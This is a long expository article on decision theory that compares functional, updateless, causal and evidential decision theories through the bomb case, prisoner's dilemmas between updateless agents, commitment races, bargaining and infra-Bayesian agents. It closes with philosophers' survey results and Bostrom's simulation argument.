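Under CDT and EDT, you pay the $100 and live. MacAskill is arguing against functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. An agent who follows FDT asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results everywhere that procedure runs, including in the predictor's simulation. If the procedure had returned "left" in the simulation, the predictor would have put no bomb in the left box, and she could have taken that box for free. She therefore takes the left box and burns, because FDT recommends the output with the best results overall.

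In a reply to MacAskill, Demski describes FDT as a deliberately loose umbrella term and UDT as a more precise illustration of the same idea. An updateless agent also takes the left box. Few academic decision theorists accept FDT. *Functional Decision Theory*, a critical blog post from 2026, claims that you could count them on one hand.

### Before and after you see the bomb

Suppose your life is worth *V* dollars to you. Before the predictor makes her forecast, a policy of going left if you see a bomb has an expected cost of *V*/10²⁴, because you will see one only if she makes a mistake. A policy of going right costs $100 in practically every case. Going left is therefore better if *V* is below $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If you value your life at $10 million, going left is better as long as the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000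 cases. With a less reliable predictor, an FDT agent would go right.

MacAskill objects that you are no longer choosing a policy. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring should choose the act with the best result. You know that the left box means death and the right one means losing $100, so under this principle you should take the right one. MacAskill answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of such things by saying that a similar principle for near-certainty would do. Paying in counterfactual mugging also violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

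*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) replies that people who would go left almost never see a bomb. Out of 10²⁴ of them, about one burns, and the rest live and keep their $100. The post quotes a comment that compares MacAskill's argument to calling the passengers of a crashed plane morons for boarding it. But those passengers didn't know their plane would crash, while you know about the bomb and can still avoid it. You are more like a traveller who knows her plane will crash and boards it anyway because flying is safe on average.

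A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* questions whether the scene with the bomb is real. The predictor can work out what you would do on seeing a bomb even if you never see one. If you would go left, the commenter argues, the scene takes place almost entirely in her calculations. Another commenter answers that whatever is happening to you is real by definition. When a reader of *On Functional Decision Theory* passed on a version of the first commenter's argument, Schwarz similarly replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical.

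MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulation also sees a bomb. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), the predictor forecasts what you would do in exactly this situation, so a simulated you would have the same evidence as the real you. A causal decision theorist who cares about the real person could then settle on either box. If she expects to go right, she is as likely to be real as simulated, and going left would risk her life to save $100. If she expects to go left, the real person almost never sees a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation. Going right would then make the predictor put a bomb in the left box, which the real person would take.

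A selfish person should go right whether she is real or simulated, because her life is at stake if she is real and she has nothing of her own to lose if she is a simulation. In his reply to MacAskill, Wei Dai accepts that a version of the bomb argument works against UDT if we apply the theory to humans instead of AIs.

### Supposing a different output

MacAskill writes the expected utility of an act *a* under FDT in a form equivalent to

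EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* † *a*) · *U*(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, and *P*(*s* † *a*) is the probability of *s* if the agent's decision procedure were to return *a*. CDT has the probability of *s* if she were to perform *a* in its place, and EDT has the probability of *s* given that she performs *a*.

Yudkowsky and Soares call two systems "subjunctively dependent" on a function if both compute it. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) gives the example of someone who predicts that a calculator will display 76 for 34 + 42. Her prediction doesn't cause the calculator's output, but both depend on addition. In the bomb case, you and the simulation both depend on your decision procedure.

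FDT ignores other kinds of correlation. MacAskill imagines a predictor in Newcomb's problem who bases her prediction on your nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She doesn't run anything like your decision procedure, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her forecast. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that you should take both boxes here. This is consistent, but people who take one box still tend to leave richer in this version, so a defender of FDT can't justify taking one box just by pointing out that people who do so tend to end up richer.

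It is also unclear when two processes run the same procedure. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means the same on both, but the same thing in different notation if the foreign sign marks positive numbers. He concludes that the answer depends on how we interpret the display, and that there is no further fact about whether the predictor ran your procedure. The defender replies that both machines contain the same routine for working out the sum, whatever anyone takes the sign to mean. This may answer the calculator example, but it isn't a general test. Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT will require a theory of when algorithms are similar.

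They also acknowledge that it needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. Suppose that your procedure, given everything you see in the room, returns "right". Because the procedure and its input are fixed, that output is as much a mathematical fact as a digit of pi. To evaluate going left, you have to suppose that this fact is false and work out what else would then be true. You want to end up with a world just like ours except that the procedure returns "left" and the box is empty. But when MacAskill tries to imagine that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336, he arrives at a world with radically different laws of nature and no atoms or electrons.

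Schwarz identifies three difficulties. First, as with the altered digit of pi, supposing that your procedure returns "left" would let you derive anything, including both that the box is empty and that it holds a bomb. Second, if some rule blocks these derivations, your credences under the supposition are no longer ordinary probabilities, because you remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. Third, it is unclear how far the change spreads. If your procedure returned something different here, it might also do so in other problems, and an FDT agent might then choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in one of those problems.

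Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use an ordinary supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who goes left in this situation". This could have been true without any change in mathematics, and if it had been, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb in the box. But using this supposition doesn't answer his objection about blackmail. An FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer because blackmailers tend to avoid people who would refuse. She favors refusing because she imagines cases in which nobody blackmails her and there is nothing to refuse. Likewise, the cases that make going left look good are ones without a bomb, and you can see a bomb in front of you.

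### The miserable parent

In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, you are deciding whether to have children. You know that having them would make your life miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents decided against children in this situation, there is a good chance you would never have been born.

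Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to you, a miserable life with children is worth 20 and not existing is worth 0. Suppose also that there is a 90 per cent chance you wouldn't exist if your decision procedure returned "no" to having children. Then "no" has an expected value of 10 and "yes" has an expected value of 20. An FDT agent therefore has children and gets a life worth 20, while a causal decision theorist has no children and gets a life worth 100.

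A commenter replied that the case is inconsistent. If each generation reasons exactly like the one before, the first ancestor in the line had no such father to consider and would have had no children, so the later generations couldn't exist. Schwarz answered that he meant your father only probably made the same choice as you, which makes the case possible. The commenter had argued that FDT still does better in that version because it makes you more likely to exist. Schwarz could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. The commenter's comparison works only if people who were never born count as having done badly.

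An FDT agent could avoid the problem by treating her own existence as fixed, since she is certain of it. But she is just as certain of the bomb, so she needs a reason to treat only her existence as fixed. Planning with the credences she had at birth might give her a reason, because she already existed then and hadn't yet seen the bomb. Her answer would then depend on the choice of prior, as in counterfactual mugging.

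### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that agents who follow it get more utility. In the bomb case, whether they do depends on which agents we compare.

| | Go left on seeing a bomb | Go right on seeing a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who faces the predictor | one death in 10²⁴, otherwise no loss | almost everyone loses $100 |
| Only people who see a bomb | death | a loss of $100 |

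Demski defends the comparison that includes everyone who faces the predictor. He argues that a decision problem should come with a "construction", a well-specified way of putting agents into the situation, and that we should judge agents by how they do across all of it. MacAskill's description includes the predictor's error rate, so it already implies that other outcomes were possible.

MacAskill had objected to an earlier form of this standard, which judges choices by their expected utility under the prior. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. Judged by the prior, the avocado sandwich still seems better. Demski replies that, even by the prior, a policy of eating whichever you turn out to like is better than always eating avocado. This answers the example and clarifies the standard, but someone looking at a bomb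 can still ask why she should apply it.

Schwarz would compare how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. By that measure, he says, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits he can't prove his test is better. He also points out that an engineer can get some of FDT's advantages by changing what a CDT agent wants. An agent too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse to pay, and blackmailers will learn to avoid it. This doesn't make a CDT agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

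MacAskill separates the question of which act is right from that of what kind of person to be, and would use CDT to answer both. Before the simulation, a causal decision theorist could have good reason to turn herself into someone who goes left. If she then faced the predictor's one mistake, she would burn. On MacAskill's view, her act would be irrational even though it came from a disposition she had been rational to adopt. FDT's defenders want a single standard for the disposition and the act, so they may have to accept that going left is rational even when she burns.

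### An optimality proof for personal decision theory

Sjölander (2026) complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that authors often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He imagines a policy-maker who can make a whole population adopt a decision theory *d*, for example through education. He measures *d* by the population's average utility afterwards, *E*(*U*(*d*)).

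He represents each decision problem as a set of equations in which every variable depends on its causes and a random term. An agent is one complete set of values for the random terms. To find what would happen if she acted differently, we replace the equation for her act with a fixed value and recalculate everything that depends on it.

Sjölander uses this framework to define personal decision theory (PDT), under which an agent chooses the act she expects to be best for her in particular. Under his definition of CDT, she would choose the act with the best average effect in the population. Suppose smoking is better for 60 per cent of people and not smoking is better for the other 40 per cent, with a utility of 1 for the better choice and 0 for the worse one. If everyone follows CDT, they all smoke and the average utility is 0.6, compared with 1 if everyone follows PDT. Sjölander suspects that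 some authors had the personal version in mind when they wrote about CDT.

He proves that no theory has a higher average than PDT if agents' models are correct and their decision theory affects their utility only through their acts. For PDT, a correct model means the agent knows exactly what would happen to her after each act. The result is hardly surprising under these assumptions, since an agent who knows the outcome of every act takes the best one. The assumptions also exclude a predictor who responds to the agent's decision theory, so the theorem doesn't apply to the bomb case or the usual form of Newcomb's problem.

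Sjölander analyses Newcomb's problem separately. Let *x* be the small sum that is always there, *z* the large sum that depends on the forecast, and Δ the increase in the probability of a two-box forecast when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. PDT and CDT agents both take two boxes, and they do better than EDT agents only if

Δ < *x*/*z*.

With payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT agents do better if Δ is more than 0.1 percentage points. By the same measure, a population that goes left would do better in the bomb case than one that follows PDT, because a PDT agent who sees a bomb goes right. So FDT does better on the policy-maker's average in the kind of case that the optimality theorem leaves out.

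### Treating one's own act as evidence

Two recent designs for learning agents avoid supposing that a mathematical fact is false. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, present a framework called MUPI for agents that model themselves as part of the world. Such an agent has a prior over possible universes, each of which assigns probabilities both to what the agent does and to what it observes. Its own acts are therefore evidence about which universe it is in. If a universe *λ* gives an act the probability *λ*(*a*), and the agent's weighted average over all universes is *ρ*(*a*), then after the act

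new weight of *λ* = old weight of *λ* × *λ*(*a*)/*ρ*(*a*).

The agent evaluates a possible act by making this update and predicting what it would observe next. This is a form of EDT, and it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities.

Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. It gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only the copy does and 0 if only the agent does. It assigns a 45 per cent probability to both cooperating, 45 per cent to both defecting and 5 per cent to each mixed outcome. If it cooperates, there is a 90 per cent chance that the copy does too, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7. Defecting is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5, or 2.3, so the agent cooperates.

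This method works only if the agent gives every possible act a nonzero probability. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a "grain of uncertainty" and note that a broad enough prior satisfies it, for example by including a universe where everything is random. But the agent's choice can then depend on what it believes about acts it has almost ruled out. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that both players will cooperate, and assigns the other 0.1 per cent to a universe where both choose at random. Defecting would prove that it was in the random universe, where the copy cooperates half the time. The expected payoff is therefore 3.5 for defecting and about 3 for cooperating, so the agent defects.

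Meulemans and colleagues use a prior that favours universes with short descriptions and show that it leads the agent to expect similarities between itself and others. Such a prior could include a universe in which both players defect. If that universe also had a probability of about 0.1 per cent, defecting would be worth about 2.5 and the agent would cooperate again. The agent's choice still depends on how the prior weights these unlikely universes.

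A MUPI agent also updates on everything it observes. Once it has seen the bomb, it expects to burn if it goes left, so it goes right. The framework thus avoids FDT's impossible suppositions, but its answer here differs from FDT's. Meulemans and colleagues leave FDT aside, partly because they find it hard to formalise for sequences of decisions.

### An infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent that comes closer to UDT. It stores a set of probability distributions *μ*, each with a scale factor *λ* and an offset *b*. For a reward *f*, it values a policy at the lowest figure in the set for

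*λ* · *E*_*μ*[*f*] + *b*.

When an observation rules out some outcomes, an ordinary Bayesian agent ignores the rewards it would have received there. This agent adds their expected value to an offset, *b*. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that starts with $100 can expect $550 from a policy of paying, all of it from tails. After this agent sees heads, it adds the $550 to *b*, so it still prefers paying to refusing.

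Aryal and colleagues tested how the infra-Bayesian agent learns when it can't assign a probability to danger. It chose repeatedly between two options, one of which gave a reward more often but in risky worlds could also lead to a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4 per cent, the same as for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The rate was 65 per cent for a Bayesian agent with a prior of only 1 per cent for risky worlds. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best policy, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

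For Newcomb's problem, they put $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chose a probability *p* of taking only the opaque box. A predictor with accuracy *α*, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), read this policy and forecast one box with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). The expected reward is therefore

10 × [*p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*)] + (1 − *p*).

This rises with *p* if *α* is above 0.55 and falls if *α* is below that. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy, taking one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below.

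Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the formula for the forecast, so it did not have to learn them. It also had no set of rival distributions to be cautious about, so it only had to choose the policy with the highest ordinary expected value. With a similar formula for the bomb case, it would go left. It would not need to suppose that its procedure has a different output, because its programmers would already have specified how the forecast depends on its policy. An agent without that formula would have to work out the dependence for itself, which is the problem FDT leaves open.

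## Games between updateless agents

The agent that Aryal and colleagues built knew exactly how the predictor's forecast depended on the agent's policy. An agent that plays against other agents rarely knows how their choices depend on its policy, because they are choosing their policies too.

### A hidden minority

Wei Dai used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to raise a problem for UDT. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose 90 per cent of a large population are UDT agents, 10 per cent are CDT agents, and they play this game in random pairs. Everyone knows these proportions, but nobody can tell which kind their opponent is.

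The CDT agents defect. The UDT agents all reason alike, so each chooses as if it were choosing for all of them. They average 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, if they cooperate, whereas everyone gets 1 if they defect. They therefore cooperate, and the CDT agents average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1, or 4.6.

If a share *c* of the population uses CDT, cooperating is worth 3(1 − *c*) to a UDT agent. This is more than 1 as long as *c* is below two-thirds. In that range, CDT agents score 2 − *c* more than UDT agents.

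A common argument for UDT is that other agents would want to become more like it if they could rewrite themselves. A CDT agent in this population has no reason to do so, because its average payoff would fall from 4.6 to about 2.7. Wei Dai thinks this casts doubt on the claim that UDT is a clear advance. The UDT agents have no reason to switch to CDT either, since each would expect the others to switch too, and they would all get 1.

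In a three-player version, Omega supplies two AI systems that reason like UDT agents and can't rewrite themselves, and you design the third. The first two read your program. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play, without telling them whom they face. With the same payoffs, a program that reasons as they do gets 3. If you submit a CDT agent, the other two still cooperate, because an even chance of meeting each other gives each an expected payoff of 1.5, and your agent gets 5.

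Yudkowsky asked how the two cooperative agents got into the game if it is always sensible to submit a CDT agent. Suppose each player has a designer who faces the same choice as you, and the agents know how many of them use CDT.

| CDT agents submitted | Each UDT agent gets | Each CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| One | 1.5 | 5 |
| Two | 1 | 1 |
| Three | – | 1 |

Every designer would like to submit the only CDT agent, but if two of them do, everyone gets 1. Yudkowsky also suggested that the cooperative agents might defect whenever you submit a CDT agent, to give you a reason to submit something else. If you submitted one anyway, carrying out the threat would leave them with 1 instead of 1.5, so the threat helps them only if you take it into account before you choose.

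### What gives the minority its advantage

One commenter thought the problem wasn't serious for UDT, because you always benefit when others wrongly think your choice is tied to theirs, just as you benefit from knowing that you can cheat when everyone else believes that they can't. Wei Dai replied that the CDT agents haven't tricked anyone, because the UDT agents know how many CDT agents there are and assign the correct probability to meeting one.

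Defectors can also gain without secrecy. Suppose agents play in groups of three and can read each other's programs. An agent that cooperates gives 3 to each of the other two, and an agent that defects gets 2 for itself. Two UDT agents grouped with a defector still cooperate, because each then gets 3 from the other instead of 2 from defecting. The defector gets 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, more than the 6 that each agent gets in a group of three UDT agents. If the payoffs are numbers of offspring, the population settles at about half defectors. Readers who discussed this game answered that the UDT agents had done what they were built to do, which was to maximize their own number of offspring, not their kind's share of the population.

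Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, considers one CDT agent among 99 "logical" agents, his name for the family that includes UDT and FDT. He argues that the CDT agent's advantage doesn't come from CDT. A logical agent with a slightly different program, which didn't see its choice as tied to the others', would also defect, but would still do well in Newcomb's problem.

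Yudkowsky also argues that the tournament isn't fair, because the ordinary logical agent faces opponents that mirror its choice and the CDT agent doesn't. He compares it to a case where each agent finds a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if the logical agent's program would pick up the bill. The CDT agent takes the money and thinks the other agent foolish for leaving it, but their choices had different consequences. Still, he concedes that such cases technically refute the claim that logical agents do well on every problem that is fair to CDT agents and on other problems too, and that the tournament looks like a fairly natural situation.

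The variant program is a problem for UDT's defenders. Wei Dai points out that agents with different makers won't have identical programs, so UDT agents will rarely cooperate in practice unless the link between them holds despite small differences in their programs. But if the link does hold, the variant can't safely defect either.

Another suggestion was that UDT agents could get the same advantage from a label. Suppose all the agents use UDT, and 90 per cent are in blue rooms and 10 per cent in red. If the agents in red rooms have always known their colour, they can defect and rely on the blue majority to keep cooperating. An agent that learns its colour later should follow the plan it would have made beforehand. If the plan is to defect only in red rooms, agents average 2.7 in blue rooms and 4.6 in red, so the overall average is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6, or 2.89. If everyone cooperates, the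 average is 3, so the agent cooperates whatever its colour.

A different reply is that the outcome depends on group size. If two groups each choose the policy that is best for their own members, the smaller group can exploit the larger, because the larger loses more if its members stop cooperating with each other. Wei Dai answered that the situation isn't symmetrical. If 90 per cent of the population uses CDT and 10 per cent uses UDT, everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1, so the UDT agents gain nothing from being the smaller group.

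He also denied that UDT agents cooperate because they care about their group. A UDT agent would take over another one if it could do so without losing anything. The commenter who had proposed this explanation replied that the right decision theory might produce something like concern for others. A newly built agent that hasn't yet looked at its goals has a reason to commit to cooperating with every agent in the same position.

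### Chicken

The three designers each want to be the exception, and they all suffer if two of them insist on it. The game of Chicken has the same structure with two players. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose your payoffs are:

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 2 | 1 |
| You go straight | 5 | −10 |

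You could wait to see what the other driver does, then swerve if she goes straight and go straight if she swerves. You would never crash, but if she learns your policy, she can throw her steering wheel out of the window where you can see it. You then get 1 if you swerve and −10 if you don't, so you swerve and she gets 5.

You can avoid this by throwing out your own wheel first. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that she has already thrown hers out, and that otherwise she will see what you have done and swerve. Committing is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10, or 3.5. If you don't commit, you expect both of you to swerve unless she has already committed, so not committing is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1, or 1.9. Committing looks better as long as you put the chance that she has already committed below 3/14, about 21 per cent. If she reasons the same way about you, you both commit and crash.

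*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) discusses agents that choose only by the consequences of their current options, regardless of how those options came about. It describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. Such agents have a reason to commit themselves as soon as possible. An agent moves second if it knows about the other's commitment when it chooses, so the first mover doesn't have to act earlier in time.

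### How thinking can weaken a position

You can learn about a commitment without seeing it. If you think hard enough about the other driver, you may work out that she will throw out her steering wheel, which gives you as much reason to swerve as seeing her do it. If she can predict that you will work this out, she can count on you to swerve. So you might do better to commit before you think about her any further.

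An updateless agent seems well placed here because it can decide how to respond to a discovery before making it. Against an agent that updates, the updateless agent goes straight whatever it learns about its opponent, and the opponent works this out and swerves. Demski says that a UDT agent in effect tries to move first in every game, but also tries to understand how everyone else will react to its policy.

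Two updateless agents can't both move first. Each needs to understand the other to choose a good policy. But an agent that lets its policy depend on what it discovers about the other is updating on its own calculations and has given up the first move. Demski concludes that they will race to decide on as little information as possible. He adds that a policy is harder to choose than a single action because it has to cover every situation that might arise, and the race leaves less time to choose it.

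Demski suspects that agents can't coordinate without some kind of learning, even in a game they play only once. One of the best models of cooperation between agents that can read each other's programs is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other. Demski points out that the calculation showing this has the form of a repeated game, in which each program cooperates until the other has defected once. On his view, the programs are learning from imagined earlier rounds. But repeated games have many stable outcomes, some of them bad for everyone, so learning alone doesn't guarantee a good one.

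One proposed defence is to wear a blindfold, so that the other driver gains nothing by throwing out her wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is also a commitment, since it binds you to act on your prior beliefs. Two drivers could still crash if each put on a blindfold and expected the other to look.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, originally relied on a similar defence. An agent was supposed to resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. In April 2025, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The author now claims that the proposed solution might still stop a small overlap between two agents' commitments from turning into a disaster.

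### Commitments that overlap

Kokotajlo gives an example of how such an overlap could arise. Two agents commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. Suppose Ann and Bob have $100 to divide, and Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, so Ann gets two-thirds of $100 and Bob gets two-thirds of $50, or about $67 and $33.

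If Ann considers the second division fair and Bob considers the first fair, together they claim about $117. Each sees the other as a bully, and if both have committed to punishing bullies whatever the consequences, they fight.

Yudkowsky thinks that sane agents would avoid this by making greedy demands unprofitable without always rejecting them. Suppose two players are splitting $10. The first demands a share, and the second either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. If the second player considers $5 fair and the first demands $6, the second accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than $5, so she gains nothing by demanding more than $5, however early she committed to it.

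This also limits the damage from honest disagreement. If Bob demands $50 and Ann thinks he deserves $33, she can accept his demand about two-thirds of the time. They lose the money the other third of the time, but they don't fight.

Yudkowsky later said that he had been describing properties a solution should have and had no derivation of it from first principles. Wei Dai doesn't know how to turn the idea into a general decision theory. Kokotajlo agrees that agents worth calling rational would probably handle such cases well. He is more worried that the AI systems people build will reason in the cruder way at some early stage and commit themselves before they know better.

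### Haggling

In Kosoy's proposal, infra-Bayesian haggling, agents reach agreement by learning. An agent starts with its most optimistic hypotheses, under which it could guarantee itself the highest payoff, and moves on to less optimistic ones as they fail. When several such agents play each other, each begins by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demand. Once some coalition can secure what all its members demand, those agents fix their strategies, and the others keep lowering their demands.

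In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both agents start by demanding 5. If they lower their demands at the same rate, they can first satisfy both when each demands 3, by cooperating. If one lowers its demand more slowly, it may still be demanding 4 when the other has reached 1.5. They can then agree that the faster agent will always cooperate and the slower one will defect half the time. But if the slower agent is still demanding more than 4⅓ when the other reaches 1, no agreement can satisfy both. The faster agent won't accept less than 1, which it can get by defecting, so they both defect.

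Kosoy first wrote that such agents would reach efficient outcomes, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. While answering Wei Dai's questions, she realised that some of her claims were wrong. Two agents are guaranteed an efficient outcome only if they take about the same time to come down. With three or more, even identical agents can fail to reach one in some games, because they may form different coalitions. She still claims that every agent ends up with at least the payoff it could have guaranteed by itself.

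In Wei Dai's three-player game, players who bargain identically all cooperate and get 3 each. If two players lower their demands at the same speed and the third does so much more slowly, the two settle for 1.5 each by cooperating, while the third defects and gets 5. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all defect.

This suggests a reply to Wei Dai's original puzzle. A CDT agent among two cooperative hagglers could turn itself into a slow haggler and still get 5, so converting wouldn't make it worse off. But every agent would like to be the slow haggler. Kosoy compares choosing how stubbornly to haggle to playing Chicken, where a slow haggler is like the driver who goes straight.

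Kosoy argues that no decision theory could remove this problem. Any sensible driver would swerve to avoid a rock, so in Chicken a rock gets 5. If there were a single best theory, two drivers who both followed it would have to do equally well. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, for example, but with the payoffs above that is worth only 3 to each, less than the rock gets. Wei Dai replied that a rock has no decision theory, so its success doesn't raise the same puzzle as a CDT agent's. He would also be dissatisfied if the choice of how to haggle were arbitrary. Kosoy accepts that this choice depends partly on the agent's prior, and thinks that no prior is best in every possible world.

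### Whether intelligence solves the problem

Yudkowsky's objection to describing updateless agents as afraid of information also applies here. He allows an exception for a "perverse" agent that punishes others for what they have learned, but thinks such an agent would lose by doing so.

In Chicken, a driver who exploits your willingness to swerve gets 5 instead of 2. You can remove that incentive by adopting a policy of going straight whatever you learn. But the policy is good only if she hasn't adopted it too, and you have to judge from your prior how likely she is to have done so.

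Soto replies to Yudkowsky that two updateless agents with different priors may each choose the policy they consider best and still end up in conflict. He has found no convincing argument that most highly capable AI systems will arrive at compatible beliefs or ideas of fairness.

Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will be enough. As an AI system improves, it finds it easier to beat a human at Go but not to beat a copy of itself, and he thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy. More intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share.

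Competition might favour agents that commit less. An agent that commits early bets heavily on its prior, and Soto compares it to a gambler who maximises expected winnings and is likely to be ruined sooner than one who follows the Kelly criterion. But agents that always respond to what others do may lose most of their resources to bullies. Soto doesn't know which effect is stronger, or which kind of agent AI training favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* offers initial evidence from one language model, Kimi K2.6, which was more sympathetic to CDT after reinforcement learning on twin prisoner's dilemmas, even in abstract discussion.

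Soto thinks it unlikely, with a probability below 50 per cent, that most superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) will converge on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they will easily reach efficient agreements without falling into commitment races. This is a rough judgement, which he doesn't derive from a model. He accepts that such systems might find reliable rules about what is safe to learn before they get caught in a race. He also thinks that if developers saw an early system about to make a naive commitment, they could first teach it things they were already fairly sure were safe for it to know.

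## Acting when the theories disagree

Soto doubts that superintelligent systems would all settle on the same way of making decisions. Human experts haven't settled on one either. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers a hundred questions. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* give the whole group's answers, and the blog post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* also gives the decision theorists' answers.

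| | All philosophers | Decision theorists |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: take one box | 31% | 21% |
| Newcomb's problem: take both boxes | 39% | 73% |
| Sleeping Beauty: 1/3 | 28% | 54% |
| Sleeping Beauty: 1/2 | 19% | 8% |

The Newcomb figures come from 1,071 philosophers, 48 of them decision theorists. Only 429 philosophers, including 13 decision theorists, answered the question about Beauty. Of the 429, 40 per cent were agnostic. Seven of the 13 decision theorists were thirders and one was a halfer. Most specialists therefore give CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, and most give the thirder answer about Beauty. That pairing is one of those that are safe from Dutch books, but the figures don't show how many specialists hold both views.

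According to the blog post, decision theorists are badly wrong about Newcomb's problem, because people who take both boxes end up poorer. Decision theorists know this argument, and most of them reject it. That majority is some evidence for CDT, but about a fifth of decision theorists would take one box, so giving the rival theories no credence would be overconfident.

Wei Dai has become less confident in UDT. In 2023, he wrote that he wasn't sure it was even on the right track. He thought its supporters might have done better to present it as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, and he listed seven problems, most of them wide open. One is that a program that can read its own code could in principle work out which other programs will choose as it does, but people have no such access to themselves. He later added that UDT had looked like a clear advance at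 first, when it seemed to solve several problems at once and nobody knew how long the others would stay open.

Kosoy disagreed that the problems were wide open. She argued that they all depend on two pieces of unfinished work, on the monotonicity principle and on haggling. She also argued that progress in the theory of learning agents has supported the intuition behind UDT, if not its old formal versions. Wei Dai replied that in his experience, philosophical approaches that look close to a solution tend to run into new problems. By then, Kosoy had withdrawn some of her claims about haggling, which supports his caution. A later reviewer of his list, who had since worked on trade between agents with no causal contact, wasn't sure his examples had aged well but agreed that decision theory is in a confused state.

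### The simulation argument

Some very large conclusions depend on these unsettled theories. One comes from the simulation argument, which Bostrom published in 2003. He assumes that a computer could produce experiences like ours by simulating brains in enough detail, and that a technologically mature civilisation could run huge numbers of simulations of people like its ancestors. He concludes that at least one of three claims is true:

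- Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to reach maturity.
- Almost no mature civilisations are interested in running such simulations.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Suppose that one civilisation in 100 reaches maturity, that one in 100 mature civilisations is interested in simulations, and that each interested civilisation simulates a million histories like ours. For every real history there are then 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulated ones, so 100 out of every 101 people with experiences like ours live in a simulation. That proportion is small only if at least one of the first two fractions is tiny.

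Bostrom needs an indifference premise to get from this proportion to a belief about yourself. The premise says that if a proportion *x* of the people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no other information about whether you do, your credence that you do should be *x*. The same reasoning gives a prisoner in the dungeon a credence of 0.9 that her cell is blue. Someone who shares Adlam's doubts about self-locating credences can accept that one of the three claims is true without concluding anything about whether she is in a simulation. But she then needs to explain why the prisoner's case is different, or give up the 0.9 as well.

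Another objection is that our evidence about what computers can do comes from the world we observe, and may be false if that world is a simulation. This is similar to the cognitive instability problem for Boltzmann brains. The objection is weaker in the simulation case, because anyone who distrusts her evidence on the grounds that she lives in a simulation has already accepted that she lives in one.

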